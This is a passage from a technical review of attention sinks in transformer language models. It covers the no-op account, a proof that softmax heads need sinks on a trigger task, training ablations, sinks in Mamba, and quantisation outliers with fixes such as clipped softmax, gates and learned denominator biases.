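A massive activation at BOS is enough to make the entropy low. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that $\alpha R$ stays small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, which means BOS produces most of the effect. The other tokens could still differ from one another as much as before, so low entropy is poor evidence that the model has compressed the text's own tokens.

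An experiment on Llama 3 8B confirms that the two patterns share a cause. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at BOS, the sink rate fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1, and the entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Although a massive activation causes both patterns, they may serve different purposes.

One proposal is that early layers mix information broadly, middle layers (from about 20% to 85% of the depth) use sinks as approximate no-ops to halt mixing, and late layers make selective adjustments. In the late layers, many heads attend to the current token or the one before it. A head that attends only to the current token also mixes nothing, so a model can limit mixing without a sink.

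Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' account of the middle layers seems to contradict that of Barbero and colleagues, who describe those layers in Llama 3.1 as more active than the rest. The thresholds may explain this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink at 0.3, and Llama 3.1 8B's sink rate is about twice as high at that threshold as at 0.8. Roughly half of the model's heads fall between the two thresholds, and many of these could be in the middle layers.

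### A geometric reference point

Ruscio and colleagues explain sinks in decoders as they do in BERT, as fixed points by which the model orients its other vectors. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they identify BOS as the single reference point. In Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, they find several weaker ones that each receive 10% to 15% of the attention. Their test sentences were 6 to 50 tokens long. In Llama 3.2 3B, all 120 heads that specialised in one token attended most to the first. Qwen2.5 7B had only seven such heads, and their most common target was the comma.

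They attribute the special role of BOS to RoPE, which rotates queries and keys according to position but leaves the first position unrotated. That can't be the reason, because if $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score depends on

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

Only the distance between the two tokens matters. Shifting every position by 100 would rotate the first token too, but wouldn't change any score.

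Ruscio and colleagues' measurements of direction are also ambiguous. If a sink orients other tokens, attention should move their vectors in the direction of the sink's value vector. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, but about 0.50 in the middle and last layers. For Qwen2.5 7B, it is 0.5000 in both the middle and last layers. This suggests that they may have rescaled the cosine to run from 0 to 1, in which case 0.5 would mean no alignment.

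They also report that reference points emerge in the earliest steps of training. However, their test detects any departure from random attention, and Xu found that most sink heads form much later.

A version of the idea based on keys has better support. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and finds that the keys of ordinary tokens have positive or negative components along the direction of the sink's key. Enlarging a positive component increases the attention a token receives on average, and enlarging a negative one reduces it. The direction therefore also affects how attention is divided between image and question tokens. But this doesn't show that sinks form to provide a common scale. If most queries point towards the sink's key, any token whose key has a positive component in that direction would get a higher score anyway.

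### Whether the sink carries global information

Some work on models that process images, video or sound describes the sink as a carrier of global information. That description seems incompatible with the causal mask, since the BOS vectors are the same whatever text follows.

The apparent conflict comes partly from two meanings of "global". *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* argues that, because most tokens attend strongly to the sink, its value vector adds a shared bias to all their outputs. The paper calls this a global signal, and it is global in that it reaches every token, but it needn't contain anything about the input. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper for the claim that sinks can carry global information, which is easy to read as a claim about the input.

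The Omni-LLM study also let the sink attend to later tokens by removing its causal mask in every layer from the one where the sink first appears to the second-to-last. The head outputs at the sink remained nearly identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points across two models and two benchmarks. A massive activation at the sink could explain this, because adding a vector of ordinary length barely changes the direction of a very long one.

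In another test, setting the largest entry of the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 65.79% to 61.31% on one benchmark and from 54.14% to 48.62% on another. The paper infers that the key carries functional information, but the no-op and over-mixing accounts also predict this loss.

Zhu and colleagues show that BOS can carry information about the input if they let it attend to the whole prompt in one layer, chosen separately for each model and benchmark. Before this change, its vector was nearly the same for every input. Afterwards, they could use the vector to identify the right input among 500 in up to 68% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by guessing.

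Average accuracy was 0.29 to 1.36 points above the best alternative method in four vision-language models, and 3.60 and 1.44 points above it in two text-only tests of language models. Attention to BOS fell by between 2 and 52 percentage points in every model analysed. The models can evidently use an informative BOS even though they attend to it less, perhaps because the new content changes the key that heads had learned to attend to.

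An image token that acts as a sink can already contain information about the whole image when it enters the language model, because a vision encoder usually processes the image first. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which image tokens attend to each other freely and only the text is causal. The first image token can then gather information from the rest of the image, but not from the text that follows. The paper also describes early tokens in ordinary language models as carriers of shared context, but the first token in those models contains no information about other tokens.

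Even when a visual sink contains such information, the model may not use it. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, compared six ways of detecting visual sinks in ten vision-language models. The only one that worked measured how closely an image token's key aligned with the key of the text sink. When they reduced a visual sink's alignment to the median for image tokens, attention returned to the text sink and the models' answers stayed the same. This suggests that heads use visual sinks as substitutes for the text sink, and that the answers don't depend on what those image tokens contain.

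## The trigger task: whether softmax makes a sink necessary

The over-mixing hypothesis explains why sinks might be useful, but a model could still work without them. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax head needs a sink to solve one simple task. The task is modeled on the behavior of heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which act only when a particular token appears.

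### The task and the theorems

Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector with at least five entries. The first three entries mark whether the token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest hold random content, except at BOS, where they are zero. BOS always comes first, and a single trigger appears at a random later position $j$. The model has to output

$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i=j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

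At the trigger, the target is the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At every other position, it is zero. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible sequence, so a model can't succeed by having its value vectors cancel in most sequences.

The theorems cover causal models made only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no MLPs, residual connections or position encoding. A model with a single softmax layer must have a sink if its loss is low enough. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a loss $\eta$ above zero such that every single-layer model with a loss of at most $\eta$ behaves as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sequences, every non-trigger position gives BOS at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention.

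For a model with several softmax layers, the guarantee is much weaker. If the loss is small enough and the trigger comes at position 3 or later, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one non-trigger position after BOS puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on BOS in at least one layer.

Ran-Milo proves that a single layer of ReLU attention can solve the task with exactly zero loss while giving BOS no weight at any non-trigger position.

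### The proof with three tokens

The single-layer proof relies almost entirely on the sequence BOS, $z$, trigger, where $z$ is an ordinary token. Let $V$ be the value matrix combined with the output matrix, so that the head writes $\sum_k a_{ik} V x^{(k)}$ at position $i$. Let $b$ be the BOS vector and $t$ the trigger vector.

BOS can attend only to itself, and its target is zero, so $Vb$ can be no longer than $\eta$. At the second position, the head writes $a_{21}Vb + a_{22}Vz$, and the target is again zero. It follows that

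$$a_{22}\,\|Vz\| \le 2\eta$$

If there is no strong sink at this position, $a_{22}$ is at least $\epsilon$, and the length of $Vz$ is at most $2\eta/\epsilon$. As the loss approaches zero, the value map must therefore send $z$ close to zero.

But the trigger needs $z$. At the third position, the target is $(z+t)/2$ and the head writes

$$a_{31}Vb + a_{32}Vz + a_{33}Vt$$

The first two terms are close to zero, which leaves a multiple of $Vt$. Changing $z$ can change the multiple through the attention weights, but not the direction. Take two crushed tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in one content entry. Their targets differ by $(z-z')/2$, but their outputs can differ noticeably only along $Vt$. Since there are at least two content entries, the direction of at least one is well away from $Vt$, and the output can't reproduce a change in that entry. The error therefore can't approach zero, which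 contradicts the assumption.

Two such tokens exist whenever the sink fails with some fixed probability. The tokens for which it fails can't all have nearly the same value in any content entry, because their distribution has a bounded density.

The same argument applies to longer sequences because adding a token to a softmax can only lower the other tokens' weights. A token that gets a tenth of the attention late in a sequence would get at least a tenth if only BOS came before it.

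The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger. If the trigger comes directly after BOS, the target is the trigger's own vector, so $Vt$ can't be short. Later positions can therefore give the trigger at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$ of their attention, or about 4% when $\eta$ is 0.01. Removing the trigger from the sequence would only raise the remaining weights, so the result for positions before the trigger also applies to those after it.

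### ReLU and other ways to compute the weights

In the ReLU version, Ran-Milo divides each weight by the number of tokens after BOS:

$$a_{ik} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ik})}{i-1}$$

The solution assigns a score of 1 from the trigger to every token except BOS, and 0 to all other pairs. At a non-trigger position, all the weights are zero, so the head outputs zero. At the trigger, each of the $j-1$ tokens after BOS gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which produces the average exactly.

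Without the division, ReLU attention would compute a sum, and doubling the sequence would double the output. Unlike the divisor in a softmax, this one doesn't depend on the scores, so the weights can still all be zero.

Some other kinds of attention besides softmax also need a sink for this task. Ran-Milo notes that the proof uses just two properties: the weights at each position add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and inserting another token never raises the weight of an existing one. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the exponential function. It does require the minimum total, which Xiao and colleagues' "Zero Sink" model removes by adding 1 to the denominator.

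The condition on inserted tokens excludes some common models, such as those that use ALiBi. In these models, an extra token between BOS and the current token moves BOS further away and lowers its score, which can raise the weights of nearby tokens. The argument for the second position still works because it doesn't involve inserting tokens, but the proof for later positions would need changes.

### Models trained on the task

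Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. In the single-layer softmax model, every non-trigger position gave nearly all its attention to BOS. This hardly varied across 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8. The ReLU model gave BOS almost no weight.

The deeper models had several heads per layer and residual connections, so the theorems don't cover them. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads had strong sinks. A softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer had at least one sink head in every layer, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. Matching ReLU models had no sinks.

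### Where the necessity ends

Setting the target to zero assumes much of what the no-op account is meant to explain. Language models are trained to predict words, and no individual head has its own target. A head could write something harmless by default, and later layers could correct for it. The task also requires a zero output at BOS, which can attend only to itself under the causal mask, so BOS has a short value vector in the proof. The proof therefore doesn't carry over directly to BERT, where [SEP] can attend to other tokens.

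With two heads, the model doesn't need a sink at non-trigger positions. If the heads have opposite value matrices and both spread their attention evenly at those positions, their outputs cancel. At the trigger, one head averages the tokens after BOS, while the other attends to BOS and outputs zero. This solves the task to any desired accuracy. The two-head models that Ran-Milo trained still formed sinks, so training seems biased toward sinks even when the task doesn't require them.

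The theorem for deep models is weak because it guarantees only one sink and requires a very small loss. Its proof considers only the second position. If each of $D$ layers keeps at least $\epsilon$ of that position's attention on $z$, at least $\epsilon^D$ of $z$ reaches the output. The theorem applies only when the loss is small compared with $\epsilon^D$. To guarantee a 90% sink somewhere in a 32-layer model, the loss would have to be below $10^{-32}$.

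A deep model can bring its output at ordinary tokens close to zero without a strong sink. Suppose that in every layer, each ordinary token divides its attention evenly among BOS and the ordinary tokens up to and including itself. The trigger computes its average in the first layer and attends only to itself afterwards. No ordinary token gives BOS more than half of its attention, but each layer halves what remains of $z$ at the second position. After ten layers, less than 0.1% is left there, and at most 1.5% of the weight at the sixteenth position is still on ordinary tokens.

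These layers also have no residual connections, so each layer's output replaces the token's vector. Attending only to BOS therefore erases the token instead of leaving it unchanged.

Real heads probably don't need to be almost perfectly silent either. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* treats the sink as a gate that can be partly open. If the sink $s$ has a value vector of zero, the head's output is

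$$o_i = (1-a_{is})\,\bar o_i, \qquad 1-a_{is} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \ne s} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{is}\Big)$$

where $\bar o_i$ is what the head would write without the sink and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head that gives the sink 70% of its attention writes at 30% of full strength. If a model tolerates that much from an idle head, 70% is enough. The weight close to 100% in the theorem follows from requiring an error close to zero.

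The theorem therefore makes the no-op argument precise for a single head that must output nothing at some positions and useful information at others. Whether this explains the sinks in language models depends on how those models behave when their training or attention mechanism changes.

### Changing the training but keeping softmax

Gu and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens. The standard version had a sink rate of 18.18%, measured on 64-token texts without BOS. They then changed one part of the training at a time.

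Sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and became stronger afterwards. A lower learning rate delayed them and left fewer of them, even when the model trained for longer to compensate. Batch size made no difference. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, had a strong effect.

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 15.20% | 18.18% | 41.08% | 37.71% | 6.13% | 0.01% |
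| Validation loss | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 5.24 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the sink rate but made predictions slightly worse, so more sinks don't imply a better model. At the highest weight decay settings, the model learned poorly and the sinks disappeared.

Attention sinks also disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on much less text, as little as 50 million tokens. They found that overfitting wasn't the reason. These results fit the no-op account, since a model that has learned few useful heads has little to switch off.

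The training text also influenced where the sink formed. When the researchers replaced the first token of every training sample with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.03%. When the first two tokens were random, the sink mostly moved to the second position, where the rate was 14.08%, compared with 1.98% at the first. When only the second token was random, the sink stayed on the first. Evidently, a token does not attract the sink just because it is no help in predicting the text. But placing the same token second or third in every sample did move the sink to that token.

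The sink also moved when the first five tokens served as a prefix that the model didn't have to predict. It formed among these five instead of always on the first. When each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the text rather than moving to the oldest token in each window. With small windows, sinks didn't form at all, perhaps because too few tokens could attend to the first one for it to be useful.

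All these models used softmax, but their sink rates ranged from almost zero to 41%, so softmax alone is not sufficient to produce sinks. Poor training explains only some of the low rates. Barbero and colleagues' models trained on 128-token samples also had almost no sinks, but they predicted about as well as the others.

### Giving heads an extra key

Gu and colleagues next gave the heads something other than the first token to attend to. In one version, every sample began with a learned sink token, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. In others, each head had its own extra key, with either a learned value vector or one fixed at zero. A control version added a learned vector to each head's output without adding a key.

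| Version | Sink rate on the extra token or key | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Extra key with a learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Extra key with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Extra output vector, no key | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

When the model has an extra key that contributes nothing to the output, the whole sink moves to that key. The number of heads that use it as a sink is about four times the number that use the first token in the ordinary model, probably because the extra key, like BOS, carries no content that could be lost.

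The researchers then fixed the extra key's value vector at different lengths. When the vector had length 1 and pointed along a single dimension, the sink rate on the extra key was 70.03%. It fell to 44.43% at length 5 and to 1.51% at length 20, while the loss barely changed. At length 20, the first token had a sink rate of 25.88% instead.

This experiment tests whether a constant output works as well as no output, which the BERT and GPT-2 measurements couldn't do. The long vector is the same for every text, so it carries no information, but most heads avoid it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model can't easily remove the vector's effect on the predictions. One reason may be that the amount a head adds varies with the attention weight. A head that gives the key 90% of its attention at one token and 60% at another adds different amounts of the vector, so later layers can't cancel it by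 subtracting a constant.

### Attention with and without normalisation

Gu and colleagues' comparison of attention functions is the closest match to Ran-Milo's theorem. Sigmoid attention converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. They trained one model with these weights unchanged and another with the weights divided by their sum. They also tried ELU plus one, which also produces only positive weights.

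| Attention function | Weights sum to one | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

After training the models without normalisation, the researchers divided the attention weights by their sum to calculate a sink rate. The low rates therefore mean that the first token gets little attention relative to the other tokens, not just that all the weights are small.

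The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights sum to one, and only the normalised model has many sinks. This is the best evidence so far that normalisation causes sinks in language models, and it is consistent with Ran-Milo's point that the exponential isn't essential. Both models also shared the same training text and causal mask, so sinks are unlikely to come from those alone.

The difference persisted at a billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07. Gu and colleagues cautiously conclude that sinks arise at least partly because normalisation makes the attention weights depend on one another.

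### A reported sink in Mamba

If normalisation causes sinks, a model without it shouldn't need them. Mamba is such a model, replacing attention with a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. Ran-Milo cites earlier work for the claim that Mamba-based models don't have sinks. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) report in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* that one of these models, Falcon-Mamba-7B, does have sinks.

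Mamba has no attention weights, so they have to reconstruct something similar. In each channel, which processes one entry of the tokens' vectors, the state $h$ changes according to

$$h_l = e^{-a\Delta_l}\,h_{l-1} + \Delta_l B_l x_l, \qquad y_l = C_l \cdot h_l$$

The gate $\Delta_l$ depends on the current token. A large value replaces much of the old state with new input, and a small one mostly preserves the old state. Writing out all the updates gives the output as a weighted sum of the inputs:

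$$y_l = \sum_{j \le l} A_{lj}\, x_j, \qquad A_{lj} = (C_l \cdot B_j)\,\Delta_j\, \exp\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta_k\Big)$$

Nguyen and colleagues call the coefficients $A_{lj}$ hidden attention. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, can exceed 1 and don't have to sum to a fixed value. A channel can write almost nothing if all of them are small.

The researchers averaged each token's coefficients over the later positions and counted a channel as having a sink if the first token's average exceeded 0.3. They used 170 texts of 16 tokens and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth, and sinks were more common at the first token than at any other position.

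The threshold comes from Gu and colleagues, but here passing it doesn't mean that a token receives 30% of the attention. If every coefficient in a channel were 5, every token would count as a sink. The first token's average also includes the coefficient it gives itself. In a 16-token text, a value of 5 there adds 0.31 to the average, so the channel could pass the threshold even if every later token gave the first a coefficient of 0. With softmax, the first token's own coefficient could add at most 0.06.

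Nguyen and colleagues applied a softmax to the coefficients before plotting the maps. This makes the maps look like ordinary attention, but it also forces the coefficients to sum to one, a constraint that Mamba lacks. A channel whose coefficients are all zero writes nothing, but in these maps it would appear to spread its attention evenly.

Their theory doesn't clearly predict a sink either. Under simplifying assumptions, such as parameters that stay the same from layer to layer, they prove that the tokens' vectors converge to the first token's direction or its opposite. This is closer to the collapse that Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent than to a sink. If all the vectors become equal, $C_l \cdot B_j$ and $\Delta_j$ are the same for every pair of tokens, and the coefficients depend only on distance. The first token then has the smallest coefficient because it is the furthest away.

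A large coefficient would also mean something different from a large attention weight on a softmax sink. The coefficient multiplies the first token's input directly, so that token contributes a lot to the channel unless its input is close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the size of these products, so there is no evidence of a no-op.

They describe their result as the first observation of an attention sink in a state-space model, the family that includes Mamba. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, had already described a "state sink" in Mamba, but they measured the gate $\Delta$, which tends to be larger at BOS and line breaks. They consider it a different mechanism from the softmax sink, since raising the gate at one token doesn't lower it at the others.

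They had expected four other measures of sinks in Mamba to pick out largely the same units as their own measure, with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was only 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 by chance. Which parts of Mamba count as sinks therefore depends heavily on the measure.

The units that Jiang and Zhang identified don't appear to be idle, either. When they suppressed the units' output in the largest model of each of two Mamba generations, the models went from finding a hidden piece of information in all 30 test texts to finding it in none. In a softmax model, by contrast, removing a head that attends mostly to BOS usually does little harm. A state sink may instead help Mamba mark where a text or line begins, a use for special tokens that would not depend on weights summing to one.

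## Models given another way to do nothing

If heads attend to sinks because softmax gives them no other way to do nothing, giving a model another way should weaken or remove its sinks. Results from small models fit this prediction. When Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra key, the sink moved to that key. Models with unnormalised sigmoid or ReLU attention formed almost no sinks. Researchers have also tried other methods, some in models with billions of parameters, where the results fit the prediction less clearly.

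The prediction is about attention patterns, not model quality. A head that can already do nothing by attending to [SEP] or BOS may gain little from a second way to do so, and a model could therefore lose its sinks without getting better. A model could also improve for an unrelated reason and keep its sinks.

### Why 8-bit arithmetic fails in BERT

The first of these switches came from work on an engineering problem. Developers often quantise a trained model, which means storing each of its numbers in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory to a quarter. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) tried this on BERT-base in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, and its average score on the GLUE tests fell from 83.06 to 71.03. When they stored only the weights in 8 bits, the score was 83.23, so the drop came from quantising the activations,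 the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text.

A few extreme values are enough to cause large errors when activations are stored in eight bits. Suppose all the activations in a layer lie between −1 and 1 except one, which is 735. Eight bits provide 256 evenly spaced levels. If these cover the whole range, they are about 2.9 apart, and every number between −1 and 1 rounds to zero. If they cover only −1 to 1, the small numbers keep most of their precision, but 735 becomes 1.

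To find the source of the problem, Bondarenko and colleagues kept one group of activations at a time in full precision. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 42.67% with all activations in 8 bits. Keeping only the residual stream after each MLP in full precision raised it to 82.56%, and doing so in just layers 10 and 11 raised it to 81.24%. The outliers there occurred in a few dimensions, usually at [SEP] tokens. They produced extreme attention scores in some heads of the next layer, and most tokens then attended to [SEP].

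### From a no-op to an outlier

In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the outliers are a by-product of attention heads learning to do nothing. To put nearly all its attention on [SEP], a head needs that token's score to be much higher than the others. But the model normalises its vectors between layers, which shrinks large values. The MLP in the previous layer must therefore output an enormous value to leave a large enough gap after normalisation.

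As evidence, they report that more than 97% of the outliers in layers 10 and 11 of a fine-tuned BERT were at [SEP], periods and commas. They then examined a head that attends mainly to these tokens. They chose it because dimension 180, which has the most outliers, falls in the third block of 64 dimensions, and they assign that block to the third head. This assignment is doubtful, since each head in BERT computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 dimensions. But the head does behave as they describe, and they found similar patterns in several others.

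*Outlier Suppression* (2022) finds outliers on the same tokens and on common words such as "the", "and" and "of", and suggests a different cause, the frequency of these tokens in the training text. Changing the attention mechanism while keeping the training text the same can distinguish between the two explanations.

### Clipped softmax and a gate in BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues tested two changes. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

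$$a'_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,a_{ij} + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, a weight of 50% becomes 48.5%, and any weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. The weights no longer have to sum to one. In a 128-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 0.8%, so all its weights become zero and it outputs nothing, without needing a sink or a large gap between scores.

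The settings that worked fit this reading. The largest activation in BERT-base averaged 735 with ordinary softmax and 20 with $\gamma = -0.03$. With $\gamma = -0.003$, which sets only weights below 0.3% to zero, the largest activation was still 688, probably because evenly spread weights are too large to be set to zero. Clipping only at the top made no difference. In a smaller BERT trained on texts of various lengths, the best thresholds were roughly two to four times the average weight.

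The second change multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the head computes from the current token's vector. The simplest version of the gate has 65 parameters per head, or 780 in each layer of BERT-base.

Each version was trained twice on each of three models: BERT-base, the 125-million-parameter OPT (a decoder from Meta), and a small vision transformer. The table gives perplexity for the language models and ImageNet accuracy for the vision transformer.

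| Model | Attention | Full precision | Largest activation | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gate | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT | Gate | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
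| Vision transformer | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| Vision transformer | Gate | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

All the BERT models were trained on the same text, so [SEP] and the periods were equally common for each, yet the largest activation shrank by a factor of about 34 with clipped softmax and 19 with the gate. Frequency may influence which tokens carry the outliers, but it can't explain why they grow so large. This is good evidence that BERT's outliers come from how its heads do nothing. It is less direct evidence about the sink itself, because the size of the activations doesn't measure how much attention [SEP] still receives.

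Clipped softmax failed on OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation. The causal mask may be part of the reason. The tenth token in a decoder can attend to only ten tokens, so if it spreads its attention evenly, each gets 10%, and a clipping threshold of 1% would set none of these weights to zero. Heads would then still need a sink for tokens early in the sequence.

The gate also has to be easy for the model to learn to use. When the gates started out almost fully open, the models developed strong outliers as if they had no gates. The results also depend on model size. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the gate reduced the largest activation from 428 to 67, but full-precision perplexity rose slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21, and 8-bit perplexity was still 29.95. Bondarenko and colleagues don't claim that their methods improve models in general.

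### One more term in the denominator

A month later, in the blog post *Attention Is Off By One*, Miller (2023) accepted Bondarenko and colleagues' diagnosis but rejected both of their remedies. Miller objected that clipped weights have a gradient of zero, so training can't adjust them. Bondarenko and colleagues had counted this as an advantage because it stops the outliers from growing. Miller also objected that the gate adds millions of parameters, but the simplest version adds fewer than 10,000 to BERT-base.

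Miller's own proposal was to add 1 to the softmax denominator. If $R$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, the attention weights then sum to

$$\frac{R}{1+R}$$

instead of 1. The table compares the two versions for a head that can attend to three tokens.

| Scores | Ordinary softmax | With 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 98.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% | 98.0%, 0.7%, 0.7% |
| −5, −5, −5 | 33.3% each | 0.66% each |

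The 1 added to the softmax denominator has little effect when one token matches. If none of three tokens matches and each scores −5, the weights sum to only about 2%, so the head writes almost nothing. Ordinary softmax would give each token a weight of one third, just as it would if each scored 5.

Miller was "99.44% sure" that this would solve the outlier problem but ran no experiments. Xiao and colleagues tried it while developing StreamingLLM and found that their model still used its opening tokens as a second sink. The constant also loses its effect in long texts. If 4,096 tokens each score −5, $R$ is about 27.6 and the weights sum to 96.5%, so the head is no longer close to doing nothing, even though no token matches any better than before.

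### The learned term in gpt-oss

OpenAI adopted a flexible version of this idea in gpt-oss, two open-weight models released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator that allows it to pay no attention to any token. With a bias $b$, the weights sum to

$$\frac{R}{e^{b}+R}$$

A head with $b = 7$ would give the 4,096 tokens in the example a total of 2.5% of its attention. To attend strongly to a match, it would need a higher score for that match than a head with a lower bias would. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the biases account for 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters.

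The card's description of the architecture doesn't compare the models with versions that lack the bias. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) mentions reports that the bias makes training more stable, but argues that the bias gives only limited control over the attention weights. The paper also calls the bias itself an "attention sink", so a model with a "learned sink" in this sense may or may not have a sink token.

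Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that heads in gpt-oss-20b still attend strongly to BOS, mainly in the middle layers. The strength of this attention rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because every other layer can attend only to a window of 128 tokens, which excludes BOS in longer texts.

They suggest that the learned term can't replace BOS completely because it has no value vector. Attention to BOS can add a constant vector to a head's output, while the learned term is only in the denominator and can only shrink the output. Su and colleagues group both kinds of replacement as learned attention biases, which hides this difference.

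Gu and colleagues' results raise a problem for this explanation. In their small models, an extra key with a value of zero drew the whole sink away from the first token, so those models did not need a constant vector. But unlike the bias in gpt-oss, their extra key has a score that depends on the current query, so it can be high at tokens where the head should do nothing and low elsewhere. The bias in gpt-oss is the same at every token, so to switch off, a head has to lower its scores for all the real tokens at once. Attending to BOS may be easier, since its score can also vary with the query.

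The extra key also has to suit the individual head. When Gu and colleagues made all the heads in a layer share one extra key and value, the sink moved back to the first token.

### MiniMax and Xiaomi

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, tested the gpt-oss design, which adds a learned term to each head's softmax denominator, and decided against it. The company's M3 model uses sparse attention, in which each group of heads attends only to selected blocks of text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes the test, which used a 10-billion-parameter pilot model. The learned term took most of the attention that would otherwise go to a sink in some heads, but little in others, where the first token remained the sink.

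The researchers also compared perplexity on tasks for AI agents and found no clear or consistent improvement. They left the feature out because it added parameters and complexity and didn't fully remove the first-token sink. In the final design, the part of the model that selects blocks chooses the first block without a rule that forces it to. Every head they sampled in two layers gave the first token a substantial share of its attention.

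This counts against the simple prediction that any off switch will replace the sink, but it is weaker evidence against the no-op account. The heads that used the learned term behaved as expected. The others may have kept attending to the first token because it was easier to use, as in gpt-oss, or because they use it for something other than a no-op. Measuring the value vectors at the first token in both groups of heads would help decide between these explanations.

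Xiaomi tested the same feature and made the opposite decision. Its MiMo-V2-Flash has 48 layers, 39 of which can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter test model on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Version | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers attend to the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
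| 128-token windows in most layers, no learned term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| 128-token windows in most layers, learned term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

Adding the learned term to the model with attention windows raised its scores on MMLU and BBH above those of the model that always attends to the whole text. The term made no difference on GSM8K, where the windows alone had already helped.

The two companies' results are compatible if the learned term matters most where a head can't attend to the first token. After the first 128 tokens of a text, a head in one of Xiaomi's window layers has no fixed token to attend to, and Gu and colleagues' small models didn't form sinks when the window was small. MiniMax's heads can always select the first block. Xiaomi didn't test a version that has the learned term and attends to the whole text, which would have been the closest match to MiniMax's test. The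 models also differ in size, training and benchmarks, so this explanation is a guess.

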